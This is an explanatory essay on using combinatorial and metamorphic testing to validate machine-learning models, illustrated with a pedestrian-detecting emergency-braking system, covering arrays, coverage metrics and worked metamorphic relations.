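# Combinatorial and metamorphic testing as validation evidence for machine-learning models

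## The two methods and the claims they are asked to support

Combinatorial testing and metamorphic testing are software testing methods that engineers now also apply to machine-learning models, which are programs that learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Combinatorial testing is a way to choose test inputs. The tester lists the conditions that might affect the model and picks inputs so that every small combination of those conditions appears at least once. Metamorphic testing is a way to judge outputs. The tester changes an input in a known way and checks whether the output changes, or stays the same, as it should. Developers use the results of both methods as evidence that a model performs well or that a system containing it is safe, though the safety claim needs much more evidence.

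*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) fully documents a small example, an emergency-braking system called SMIRK that is designed for country roads and runs in a driving simulator. When a radar finds an object ahead, a model classifies the camera image as showing a pedestrian or not, and the system brakes if a collision is imminent. The model can miss a person, or it can mistake an animal or a traffic cone for a person and make the car brake unnecessarily. Borg and colleagues count unnecessary braking as a possibly fatal hazard too, since the driver has no real chance to counteract it.

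### Why a learned model is hard to test

A tester can check a payroll program against a specification. Nobody can specify, pixel by pixel, what a pedestrian looks like, so the nearest thing to a specification is the training data, a large set of pictures with the pedestrians marked. Lanus and Freeman, in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, speak of implicit requirements and point out that developers may not know beforehand which conditions affect the system. SMIRK does have numerical requirements, for instance that the model must identify pedestrians with an accuracy of 93% within 80 metres, but that number sets how often the model must be right without defining a pedestrian. Relying on training data also means that faults can come from the data as well as the code, as Marijan and Gotlieb (2022) observe in *Software Testing for Machine Learning*,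 and reading the code will not reveal faults in the data.

A test oracle is any means of deciding whether an output is correct, such as a human label. Under the definition used in *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021), the oracle problem arises when checking the result of a test is extremely hard or impossible. For street photographs, the difficulty is mostly money. Anyone can recognize a pedestrian, but someone has to look at every photograph, and companies usually pay outside firms to do it. In other fields, experts struggle too. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of malware, where even a security professional has trouble telling whether a file is malicious without running it. Lanus and Freeman add that the need for a model often implies that no other system can label the same data correctly.

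Testing the whole car reduces the oracle problem. A simulated car that hits somebody has failed, regardless of its camera model's output. Wotawa (2021) notes in *On the Use of Available Testing Methods for Verification & Validation* that the time left before a collision can serve as an automatic oracle for driving functions.

Even if labels were free, nobody could test every possible input. Ten conditions with five settings each make almost ten million scenes, and two photographs of the same scene still differ in many small ways. Pei and colleagues doubted that collecting road data, or simulating it without guidance, could cover more than a tiny fraction of the rare cases.

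With ordinary software, testers deal with this partly by measuring how much of the code their tests execute, since any code that never runs is untested. This measure reveals very little about a neural network, because the same few lines of arithmetic run for every input and the network's behavior depends on the learned numbers. Pei and colleagues found that, for most of the networks they tried, a single random input executed 100% of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons, the network's individual computing units. They proposed counting activated neurons instead, and called the measure neuron coverage.

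Neuron coverage was a reasonable idea, but it has not held up very well. In *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022) altered photographs of crowds until a person detector performed much worse, then retrained it on several thousand of these failures. The retraining helped a lot, but they found no evidence that selecting failures by neuron coverage helped any further. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) found that, in language models, inputs that cause errors added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with harmless noise, although the coverage measures did track the diversity of a test set in most configurations. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) object to a leading refinement of neuron coverage on more basic grounds, because it departs from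 the principles that adding tests should never lower a coverage score and that the order of the tests should not matter.

A better measure might fix those faults, but *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) raises one that would be harder to fix: high neuron coverage may only mean that the test set shares the biases of the training set. If the training pictures contained no wheelchair users, the model may have no neurons that respond to them, so a test set that also omits them could still reach high coverage. Combinatorial and metamorphic testing avoid this problem because the tester defines the tests from outside the model, by conditions in the world or by changes to the picture.

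### Combinatorial testing

In combinatorial testing, a factor is a condition that may affect the model, and a value is one setting of it. Suppose the pedestrian detector is tested on three factors with three values each: light (day, dusk, night), weather (clear, rain, fog) and distance (near, medium, far). There are 27 possible scenes, but nine well-chosen ones are enough to include every pair of values from different factors, such as night and rain, at least once. Testers call such a set a covering array. It may well include a nearby pedestrian on a rainy night but leave out a distant one in the same conditions. The reduction in scenes is modest with three factors but grows quickly as more are added.

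Testers can justify covering only small combinations of parameters by experience with ordinary software, where interactions among a few parameters account for most failures, according to *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023). Whether learned models fail in the same way is a separate empirical question, but there is at least some reason to test combinations. In *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019), an object detector's output changed with the type of vehicle and the colours of the vehicle and the pedestrian's trousers, while the rest of the scene stayed the same. The same paper warns that a fault may depend on more factors than the tests combine.

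Combinatorial testing descends from the statistical design of experiments, which plans trials so that a few runs cover many settings of several factors. Software testers adopted it to find faults, and *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) applied it to machine-learning data, using handwritten digits. In machine learning, the tester often creates no new inputs, but takes an existing data set, reads factors such as light, weather and distance from each picture's annotations, and counts which combinations are missing. Whether the tester creates inputs or uses existing ones, the result depends on the list of factors. If a detector has trouble with umbrellas and nobody listed umbrellas as a factor, coverage can be complete without revealing the problem. Lanus and Freeman warn that leaving out an important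 factor can make the coverage figure misleading.

### Metamorphic testing

Suppose a model detects a pedestrian in a picture, and a tester then makes the picture slightly brighter. The pedestrian hasn't moved, so the model should still detect one in the same place. The original picture is the source test, the brighter one is the follow-up test, and the rule that connects their outputs is a metamorphic relation. The tester can check this rule without labeling either picture. If the detection disappears, the tester knows that at least one of the two outputs is wrong, but not which one.

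Pei and colleagues found such a failure in a steering model that correctly turned left on one road picture but turned right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker version of the same picture. They found the pair by comparing several models, but a metamorphic test would also catch it. Under other metamorphic relations, the output should change. *MarMot* (Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues, 2023) uses a relation in which mirroring the picture should mirror the steering angle. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Human Expertise* (2025) lists relations for vehicle perception, including one in which the tester pastes a new object into the scene and the system should detect it.

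Metamorphic testing predates its use on neural networks. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) observed that testers usually do nothing further with a test that passes, and proposed building new tests from it. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points of a network. In a large network, nobody can easily check that the path is the shortest. But if each link is the same length in both directions, the shortest path back must have the same length, so the tester can swap the two points and run the program again. If the lengths differ, the program has an error. Chen and colleagues noted that inventing such relations takes knowledge of the problem, which remains true when the inputs are images.

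A satisfied relation does not guarantee correct behaviour, as Ayerdi and colleagues note in general terms. For example, the detector could miss the pedestrian in both pictures and still satisfy the relation. A violation is not always the model's fault either, such as when the tester raises the brightness until the pedestrian is no longer visible.

The two methods fill different gaps and can be used together. Nine scenes chosen by combinatorial testing still need labels, or a metamorphic relation to replace them, and the brightness relation doesn't specify which scenes to brighten. Neither method was meant to be the only form of testing. In *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026), metamorphic testing is one layer alongside data checks and ordinary performance measurements on pictures kept out of training.

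### Verification, validation and the conditions of use

Verification is checking whether the developers built the system to its specification, and validation is checking whether the system suits its users' needs. Comparing SMIRK's model with the 93% figure is verification, while determining whether a car with that model would be of any use on a real country road is validation. A model can pass verification and fail validation if 93% is the wrong figure or accuracy is the wrong measure.

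The meanings of "verification" and "validation" vary slightly between fields. In machine learning, a "validation set" is data that developers use to check a model while they are still building it. In ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard for hazards from functions that work as designed but not well enough, verification covers hazardous scenarios known to the developer, and validation explores whether there are unknown ones. Combinatorial and metamorphic testing both fit the known scenarios better, because a person has to write down the factors and relations first.

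Whether a system is suitable for use depends on where it will be used. The operational design domain, or ODD, is the stated set of conditions in which a system should operate, and for SMIRK it is deliberately small. The operational profile is how often each condition occurs in actual use. For example, an ODD may include fog, while the profile also records how common fog is, such as two hours in a hundred. Combinatorial testing uses only the ODD. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), which comes out of work on automated trains, gives the example of a combinatorial selection that contains about as many long-snouted cats as short-snouted ones, however rare either may be in the real world. The paper proposes attaching a probability of occurrence to every class of situation in the ODD.

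Decision-makers usually see test results as part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The safety case for SMIRK's model, a single model in a very restricted domain, rests on 34 documents, data sets and other items, only some of which are test results.

### Five claims

People who say they have "tested" a model can mean rather different things. Marijan and Gotlieb trace this to two communities. Machine-learning researchers test a model to estimate how accurate its predictions are, while software testers examine how a system behaves on a range of qualities, among them correctness, robustness and reliability. It helps, then, to ask what exactly somebody wants to conclude from a test result. There are five likely answers, and they run roughly from the weakest to the strongest:

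1. A defect exists.
2. The tests exercised these conditions.
3. The outputs are stable under these changes.
4. Accuracy in these conditions is at least x.
5. The failure probability in use is below y.

One good counterexample settles claim 1. Wotawa reports a combinatorial test of an automated emergency-braking function in which 9 of 319 simulated cases ended in a crash, which is enough to show, without statistics, that the function has a problem. Because the testers chose the cases to combine conditions rather than to match the proportions found in real traffic, 9 in 319 should not be read as a crash rate of about 3%.

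Claim 2 is about the tests, not the model. Even if the pedestrian detector failed in all nine scenes, the tests would still have covered every pair of light, weather and distance conditions. The claim is still useful because an assessor learns nothing about performance at dusk from a high score on pictures taken only at noon. Claim 3 is about the model's consistency, so a detector that misses every pedestrian satisfies it. The claims therefore do not form a hierarchy in which each includes those below it.

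Claim 4 again requires an oracle, since accuracy means agreement with correct answers and somebody has to supply them. The tester also has to say which mixture of conditions the accuracy figure describes. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) reports an experiment that tested an object detector on combinatorial selections of pictures, and concludes that such testing will never reproduce the developer's quality figures. One experiment is weak support for "never", but the mismatch is what one would expect if the selection spreads its tests about evenly over the conditions and the developer's test data do not.

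Claim 5 is the one needed for a safety decision, and it requires the operational profile and a definition of failure for the whole system. If the model misses a pedestrian in one video frame, the error may be harmless because the next frame arrives a tenth of a second later. SMIRK's requirements allow for this by letting the model miss a pedestrian within 80 metres in at most one of five consecutive images, a limit it must meet in 99% of such sequences. How often the car would hit someone also depends on the radar, the brakes, the driver and how many people walk on that road, none of which are included in an accuracy figure for the model.

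## What a combinatorial test suite guarantees

Unlike most testing methods, combinatorial testing offers a mathematical guarantee that, under certain assumptions, a suitable set of tests will expose every fault of a certain kind. These assumptions often hold for ordinary software, but several fail for learned models, and a small example helps show why.

### The smallest covering array

Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, add constraints to the list of factors and values. Constraints are rules that exclude impossible or unwanted combinations. A t-way combination assigns a value to each of t factors, and a covering array of strength t contains every valid t-way combination at least once.

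Take three factors with two values each, written 0 and 1. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), use three on-off switches. For the pedestrian detector, the factors could be night, rain and dark clothing, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible tests, and four of them are enough to cover every pair:

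| Test | Night | Rain | Dark clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 011 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 110 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Any two columns contain 00, 01, 10 and 11. The three pairs of columns have four combinations each, for a total of 12. Each test contains three of these, so the four tests cover all 12 with no repeats.

Suppose the system fails only when all three values are 1, that is, when someone in dark clothing crosses on a rainy night. The set does not include 111, so all four tests pass, even though they cover every pair of values in 111: night and rain in 110, night and dark clothing in 101, and rain and dark clothing in 011. The set 111, 100, 010 and 001 also covers every pair, and it would have exposed the fault. Since both sets have complete pairwise coverage, a tester who chooses between them on that basis would find the fault only by luck.

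*Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, by Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, claims that testers can be confident the software works correctly for the input combinations contained in passing tests. The example above contradicts this if "combinations" means pairs. A passing test shows that the software works for that test's full set of inputs, but it shows this for the pairs within the set only if no other factor matters.

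### Constraints

Some combinations cannot occur, such as dense fog with visibility of ten kilometres. Qin and colleagues work through an example with three operating systems, three browsers, two kinds of network and two databases, which makes 36 possible tests. A constraint that forbids one browser on Linux over a local network removes two tests, one for each database. Nine of the remaining 34 tests cover every valid pair of values.

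Building the array without the constraints and then deleting the impossible tests is simpler, but it can leave valid combinations untested. Kuhn and colleagues show this with ten tests of an application on different computers, some of which put Internet Explorer on machines that cannot run it. Deleting those tests also removes the only test of Linux with a newer internet protocol, which is a valid combination. A program that applies the constraint from the start generates nine valid tests that cover all the required combinations.

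Constraints also make the smallest pairwise array harder to find. For factors with two values and no constraints, an exact formula gives the smallest array. Serra, Guan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* that the problem becomes NP-hard once a tester forbids some pairs, meaning that no known method is fast on every large case. This is mostly an inconvenience, because an array with a few extra tests gives the same guarantee as the smallest one.

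### How many tests it takes

Ten factors with two values each give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible tests. An array that covers every 3-way combination must include 960 combinations, because there are 120 ways to choose three of the ten factors and eight settings for each choice. Each test contains 120 of these combinations, one for each group of three factors, so eight tests would be enough if they never repeated a combination. Some repetition is unavoidable, and the array that Kuhn and colleagues give in their guide has 13 tests.

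In general, n factors with v values each give C(n, t) × vᵗ t-way combinations to cover, where C(n, t) is the number of ways to choose t factors from n. Each test covers C(n, t) of them, so an array needs at least vᵗ tests. The number actually needed grows in proportion to vᵗ log n.

Adding factors requires few extra tests, because n appears only inside the logarithm. By the formula that Serra and colleagues cite, six tests cover every pair of ten two-valued factors, and ten tests are enough for 126 factors. Adding values to each factor increases the number of tests much faster. Going from three values per factor to ten raises the minimum for pairs from 9 tests to 100, and the minimum for 3-way combinations from 27 to 1,000.

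Raising t is expensive too, since each step multiplies the number of tests by roughly v. The NIST guide works this out for an Android phone application with nine settings of three to five values each, which have 172,800 possible configurations:

| Strength t | Tests | Share of all configurations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29 | 0.02% |
| 3 | 137 | 0.08% |
| 4 | 625 | 0.4% |
| 5 | 2,532 | 1.5% |
| 6 | 9,168 | 5.3% |

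Random tests eventually cover the same combinations, but reaching the last few takes many tests. For ten factors with four values each, a covering array includes every 3-way combination in 151 tests, while random selection needs more than 900.

### The few-factors finding

A covering array of strength 3 is useful only if faults tend to involve three factors or fewer, which is an empirical question about software. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) studied 329 error reports from the development of a large NASA system for storing and analysing scientific data. They worked out how many conditions had to hold at once to trigger each failure. For example, if a microwave oven fails when the power is high and the timer is at 20 minutes, the number of conditions is two. They then compared the results with earlier studies of medical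 devices, a web browser and a web server.

The 2010 guide collects these results with two more sets of data. The table gives the percentage of failures that needed at most the stated number of factors:

| System | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | | |
| Web browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
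| NASA database | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | | |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (planted faults) | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | |

No failure needed more than six factors. Pairwise testing would have been enough for 97% of the medical-device failures but only 53% of the planted faults. Kuhn and colleagues therefore warn in the guide that pairwise testing alone is not sufficient for critical software.

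The data have weaknesses, some of which the 2004 paper points out. Only 109 of the 342 medical device recalls came with enough information to count the conditions. Some browser and server reports were ambiguous about which conditions mattered, and the researchers counted the doubtful ones as necessary, which may have made those failures look more complicated than they were. There is probably also a bias in the other direction. Somebody has to notice and understand a failure before it can enter such a table, and a failure that needs ten unusual conditions will rarely occur and will be hard to reproduce. "No failure needed more than six factors" therefore applies only to diagnosed failures. I still expect most faults in ordinary software to be simple, since six quite different systems show a similar pattern.

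### The guarantee

Suppose a fault makes the system fail whenever a certain valid combination of values occurs, regardless of the values of the other factors. If that combination involves at most t factors, all of them on the tester's list, then a covering array of strength t contains at least one test that fails.

The guarantee holds because the array contains every valid t-way combination, including the one that triggers the fault. It also covers faults that need fewer than t factors, since any valid test that triggers such a fault contains a t-way combination that includes the smaller one, and the array contains that t-way combination too. The tester still needs an oracle to notice the failure, which is easy if the program crashes and harder if a detector misses a pedestrian without raising an error.

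Kuhn and colleagues wrote in 2004 that if combinations of n or fewer parameters trigger every fault in a system, testing all such combinations is effectively equivalent to exhaustive testing. This assumes that each variable has a small set of discrete values and that the software does not depend on complex sequences of events. They added that nobody can know in advance how many factors it will take to trigger all of a system's faults, and suggested looking at the record of similar systems. If no failure in that type of application has ever involved more than four factors, they considered testing all 5-way combinations a sensible target. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* likewise calls the method "effectively exhaustive" but notes that it cannot guarantee finding every defect.

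The condition about sequences already excludes part of a driving system. If the software tracks a pedestrian across video frames, its output depends on earlier frames, and a covering array of still images gives no guarantee about that dependence.

### One test per combination is too few

The guarantee holds only if a fault appears every time its combination does. A combination such as "night and rain" describes an enormous number of pictures, and a detector may get most of them right and some wrong, even though most image models give the same output whenever they receive the same picture. Cody and colleagues also warn that testing each combination once may be inadequate because many models' outputs are partly random.

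The shortfall is easy to calculate. Suppose the model fails on a share p of the pictures with a given combination, and the tester draws k of those pictures independently and at random. Each picture passes with probability 1 − p, so all of them pass with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The probability of seeing at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model fails on 10% of rainy night pictures, a covering array that includes "night and rain" once will miss the problem nine times out of ten. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure, the tester needs 29 such pictures, the smallest k for which 0.9ᵏ ≤ 0.05. If the model fails on only 1%, the tester needs 299.

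The nine scenes that cover every pair of light, weather and distance values would then become 9 × 29 = 261 pictures. That is still manageable, but the pictures have to be independent, and 29 frames from one video of one pedestrian on one wet street are closer to a single test than to 29.

The errors may well not be random, and the failing pictures may instead share something the tester left out, such as a reflection on the road. If so, adding reflections to the list of factors can restore the guarantee for that fault, but a pairwise array is no longer enough because the fault now involves three factors instead of two.

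### A failure does not identify its cause

Learned models also make errors under ordinary conditions. If a detector is wrong on 7% of pictures regardless of light, weather or distance, the probability of at least one failure in nine independent tests is 1 − 0.93⁹, or about 48%. If the failure falls on the rainy night scene, a tester could easily mistake rain at night for the cause.

Even in conventional software, a covering array can show that a fault exists without showing which combination causes it. Suppose test 110 in the small array above fails and the other three pass. Each single value in 110 also occurs in a passing test, so no single value can be the cause. The cause could be any of the three pairs in 110, since none of them occurs in another test, or it could be the full combination. Testers can add tests that distinguish these possibilities or use a larger design called a locating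 array from the beginning, as Lanus and Freeman describe.

In both remedies, the tester lists the combinations in failing tests and crosses out any that also appear in passing tests. This is unsafe with a learned model, because if the model fails on 10% of pictures with a given combination, that combination will usually appear in a passing test and be wrongly crossed out. The tester has to compare failure rates instead, for instance between many rainy night pictures and many similar pictures taken on dry nights. Lanus and Freeman wrote in 2025 that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet applied combinatorial methods of locating faults to systems with AI components.

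### Missing factors and arbitrary bins

The guarantee covers only the listed factors, and nobody has a complete list for a learned model. Cody and colleagues encountered this problem with pictures of handwritten digits rotated by various angles. Their factors included the digit itself, whether it has a closed loop, and how much ink it uses, none of which changes much when the picture is rotated. They added a factor that does respond to rotation, based on how a separate neural network groups similar pictures. In early experiments without it, the correlation between coverage and the model's errors disappeared.

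Continuous factors such as brightness cause another difficulty because a covering array needs a short list of values. Testers of ordinary software divide the range into bins and assume that the program handles every value in a bin the same way. The specification often shows where to divide it. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a program admits employees between 9 am and 5 pm, so those two times divide the day. A careful tester also tries the minute on either side of each, since programmers often make mistakes at boundaries.

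A pedestrian detector has no such specification. It may start to fail at some level of darkness, but nobody wrote that level down, and it may differ for a person in a white coat. If the detector fails in the darkest third of the "night" bin, the result of a night test depends on which picture the tester uses, so the problem of repeatability returns.

Researchers tend to choose bins by a general rule. Cody and colleagues divided their digits into four groups of equal size according to the amount of ink. Kuhn (2023), in *Assured Autonomy through Combinatorial Methods*, describes satellite pictures with 12 features, each cut into three equal ranges. Equal ranges may give very dense fog its own bin with hardly any pictures in it, while groups of equal size put plenty of pictures in every bin but may combine dense fog with ordinary mist. Neither rule takes into account where the model's behaviour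 changes. Narrower bins would help locate such changes, but each extra value makes the array larger, and the NIST guide recommends no more than eight to ten values per factor.

### Do learned models fail because of few factors?

Even with a complete list and sensible bins, the tester still has to choose t, and the case for a small t rests on the table of ordinary software failures. In November 2023, Kuhn listed as an open research question whether small numbers of factors also account for the failures of autonomous systems. He mentioned two driving examples that fit the pattern. In one, a camera failed to recognize a white truck against a bright sky, which involves two factors. In the other, sensors missed street signs and pedestrians because of three factors, the car's angle, the rain and the position of the sun. Two examples are too few to support a general rule, and people tend to explain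 accidents with short lists of causes anyway.

There is also reason to doubt that the finding carries over to neural networks. Kuhn and colleagues suggest in the 2010 guide that failures in ordinary software may involve few factors because the decisions in its code do. Among 7,685 conditions in the "if" and "while" statements of aircraft software, 74% depended on one variable and 94% on at most two. A neural network that processes images combines thousands of pixel values at once instead of deciding through such statements, and engineers use neural networks where simple rules do not work. Lanus and Freeman similarly observe that a task in which a single feature predicts the answer generally does not require AI.

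This does not show that learned models fail in complicated ways. Darkness might degrade a detector whatever else is in the picture, and a pairwise array with enough pictures would probably reveal that. But the question "how many factors trigger the failure?" needs rephrasing before anyone can test it on a learned model. It has a definite answer for a microwave oven, while for a detector that fails on 2% of night pictures, 4% of rainy night pictures and 15% of rainy night pictures with dark clothing, the answer depends on how high a failure rate has to be before it counts. A tester who chooses t = 2 or 3 for a learned model is making a reasonable guess, without the evidence that supports the same choice for a browser.

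### Measuring coverage in existing data

When the pictures already exist, the tester can measure how far they fall short of a covering array. Following Cody and colleagues, let Uₜ be the set of all valid t-way combinations, and let Dₜ be the set of those that appear in a data set D. Combinatorial coverage is

CCₜ(D) = |Dₜ| / |Uₜ|

where the bars stand for the number of members. Lanus and Freeman give an example with four animals:

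| Animal | Hair | Live birth | Habitat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | no | yes | ocean |
| Wolf | yes | yes | woods |
| Otter | yes | yes | ocean |
| Owl | no | no | woods |

Three factors with two values each have 12 possible pairs of values. Hair and habitat appear in all four combinations. Hair and live birth appear in three, because no animal in the table has hair and lays eggs. Live birth and habitat also appear in three, because no egg-laying animal in the table lives in the ocean. The table contains 10 of the 12 pairs, so the coverage is 0.83.

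The second gap matters more than the first. Only a few species, such as the echidna, have hair and lay eggs, whereas egg-laying animals in the ocean include most fish. Coverage gives both gaps the same weight because it ignores the operational profile. A tester could also remove the first gap by declaring the combination invalid, which would raise coverage to 10 of 11 without adding an animal. Reports should therefore list the constraints alongside the coverage figure.

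A coverage percentage can be either the share of value combinations present or the share of factor pairs with all their combinations present, as Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker (2021) explain in *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement*. In the animal data the first measure is 83%, but the second is only 33% because just one of the three factor pairs is complete. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei report that 82% of variable pairs were complete in a suite of 7,489 tests of spacecraft software with 82 variables. The engineers had designed the tests carefully for other purposes, and they left gaps even with far more tests than pairwise coverage requires.

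For conventional software, there is good evidence that the share of value combinations a test suite covers predicts how well it detects faults. Qin and colleagues compared several measures on 295,624 test suites for eight open-source projects and found this share to be a valid predictor. Separate experiments are needed to determine whether it also predicts the errors of learned models.

### Comparing two data sets

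A high coverage figure for the training data is little comfort if the model will meet different combinations in use. Set difference combinatorial coverage, or SDCC, compares two data sets directly. For a target set T and a source set S, Cody and colleagues define it as

SDCCₜ(T, S) = |Tₜ \ Sₜ| / |Tₜ|

where Tₜ \ Sₜ means the combinations that appear in T but not in S. If S is the training data and T the test data, a value of 0 means that training included every combination in the test, and a value of 1 means that it included none.

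Let S be the four animals above and let T contain a sea turtle (no hair, no live birth, ocean) and an echidna (hair, no live birth, woods). T has six different pairs. Two of them, (no live birth, ocean) and (hair, no live birth), are missing from S, so SDCC₂(T, S) = 2/6, or 0.33. In the other direction, S has ten pairs and six are missing from T, so SDCC₂(S, T) = 0.6. Because the order matters, an SDCC figure is ambiguous unless the report states its direction. A combination missing from both sets does not affect the figure, so SDCC can be 0 for two data sets that lack the same combinations.

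### Counting how often combinations appear

Both measures treat a combination that appears once the same as one that appears ten thousand times. This makes sense for software with repeatable faults, where one test is enough. But a learned model usually needs many examples to learn a condition, and a tester needs many to find an intermittent error. Lanus and Freeman call this a limitation of the early measures and describe the work on frequency as preliminary.

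The basic quantity is simple. For a combination c and a data set D, the frequency is

f(c, D) = (number of items in D that contain c) / (number of items in D)

The tester can compare f(c, S) with f(c, T) for each combination c. If rainy nights make up 0.1% of the training pictures and 10% of the test pictures, SDCC shows no difference for that combination, but the frequencies differ by a factor of 100. NIST researchers have used frequencies in a similar way to compare members of a class with non-members.

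Another option is to require each combination to appear a minimum number of times. Coverage at level m is the share of valid t-way combinations that appear in at least m items. At m = 1 this is ordinary combinatorial coverage, which is 0.83 for the four animals. At m = 2 it falls to 2 of 12, or 0.17, because only two pairs occur more than once: hair with live birth, and live birth with the ocean. A tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure in any given combination that fails 10% of the time would set m = 29 and make sure the 29 pictures are independent.

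## What a metamorphic relation establishes

A covering array determines which scenes to test a pedestrian detector on, but someone still has to judge the detector's outputs. Metamorphic testing replaces part of that judgement with a rule about how pairs of outputs should relate. How much a tester can conclude from the rule depends on why it should hold and whether anyone has labelled the original images.

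### The definition

In a 2018 review of the field, Chen and colleagues distinguish a target function f, which gives the correct output for every input, from the program P that implements it. For the pedestrian detector, f gives the correct answer for each picture and P is the trained model. A metamorphic relation is a necessary property of f that connects two or more source and follow-up inputs, x₁ to xₙ, with their outputs, f(x₁) to f(xₙ). To test P, the tester puts it in place of f and checks whether the property still holds.

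Most relations have one source and one follow-up, and split into a part about inputs and a part about outputs. Hoang, Sato and colleagues, in *Policing Functions for Machine Learning Systems*, call these m and n. For the brightness test, m(x, x′) means that x′ is a brighter copy of x, and n means that the two outputs are the same. The relation is then

if m(x, x′), then n(f(x), f(x′))

*DeepRoad* (2018), which tests driving systems, writes a metamorphic relation more compactly as f(g(x)) = h(f(x)), where g changes the input and h changes the output to match. For the sine function, negating the angle negates the result, so g and h are both negation. For the brightness test, g brightens the picture and h leaves the output unchanged.

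A follow-up input can also depend on the source output. In another of Chen and colleagues' relations for the shortest-path program, the tester picks a point c on the path returned from a to b, then runs the program from a to c and from c to b. The lengths of these two paths must add up to the length of the original path. Similarly, a tester could crop a picture around the box the detector drew and check that the detector still finds a pedestrian there.

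Some useful checks are not metamorphic relations because they involve only one input. One example is checking that a sine lies between −1 and 1. Another is comparing several models on the same picture, as Pei and colleagues did to find steering failures.

In the same notation, Hoang and colleagues state that a violation implies at least one wrong output. This implication holds only if the relation is true of f.

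A pass implies much less than a violation does. Chen and colleagues point out that a program with no violations in testing may still violate the relation on other inputs. They add that even a complete set of relations might not be a test oracle, because each relation is necessary but not sufficient for correctness.

### Three kinds of expected change

The simplest kind of relation requires that the output stay the same. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) used unlabelled tweets to airlines to test models that rate a text as positive, negative or neutral. In one test they replaced place names, so that, for example, a customer who hoped for flights to Cuba now hoped for flights to Canada. The sentiment should be the same, but Google's commercial model at the time changed its answer in 20.8% of cases.

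The second kind of relation limits the direction in which the output may change. Ribeiro and colleagues added phrases such as "You are lame." to the ends of tweets, which should not make the predicted sentiment more positive. A tester can check this without knowing how negative the longer tweet is. Failure rates for three commercial models ranged from 0.8% to 34.6%.

Directional relations can reveal problems that an accuracy figure does not show. *From Principles to Practice* (2026) tested a model for satellite images of land on 5,000 changed pairs per relation. One relation required the output to change in a consistent direction with a standard vegetation index. The model violated this relation in 47.2% of cases, although its overall accuracy was strong.

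In the third kind, the output must change by a stated amount. *Testing and Validating Machine Learning Classifiers by Metamorphic Testing* (Xie, Ho and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a program that calculates standard deviations, where doubling every number in the list must double the result. The mirrored road picture that Ayerdi and colleagues use is also of this kind, since the steering angle must keep its size and change its sign.

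A metamorphic relation can require a classifier to output a particular new label, even though labels have no size. Ribeiro and colleagues used such a relation to test a model that decides whether two questions are duplicates. If both questions ask for the population of England and the tester changes "England" to "Turkey" in one of them, the correct label becomes "not duplicates".

### Code faults and unsuitable models

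Some relations follow from the definition of an algorithm. A k-nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training examples, finds the k examples closest to a new case, and returns their most common label. The distance to an example doesn't depend on its row in the training table, so shuffling the rows must not change the label it returns. If it does, the code has a fault, regardless of what the data describe.

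Even this relation can fail when two labels tie as the most common among the neighbours, because the program has to choose one and its choice may depend on the order of the data. Xie and colleagues found that Weka, a widely used open-source machine-learning package, chose the first label on its list. Renaming the labels could therefore change the prediction without any error in the code.

Other relations look just as obvious but do not always hold. One is that deleting every training example of a losing label leaves the prediction unchanged. Suppose seven neighbours vote, three for A, two for B and two for C, so the classifier predicts A. Deleting the C examples brings in the next two nearest neighbours, and if both are B, then B wins by four to three. Xie and colleagues show that the relation is guaranteed to hold only if the winning label had more than half the votes.

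They sorted their relations this way before testing Weka. Its nearest-neighbour code violated none of the necessary relations, though it violated some that users would expect to hold. Its naive Bayes code, which estimates the probability of each label from the training data, violated several necessary ones. One cause was rounding, and another was that Weka added one to the count of every label. In an example with eight training cases and six possible labels, a label that appeared in none of the cases still received a probability of 1/14, or about 7%.

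Xie and colleagues counted this as a defect, but adding one to the counts is a standard statistical technique that a programmer could reasonably defend as a design choice. Whether the code has a fault depends on which definition of naive Bayes the tester started from.

For an image model, the most important relations usually come from what users expect. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, added fog, rain and blur to road pictures and expected a steering model to choose roughly the same angle. The definition of a neural network doesn't entail this, so a correctly implemented model can still steer the car off the road in fog, perhaps because its training pictures contained no fog.

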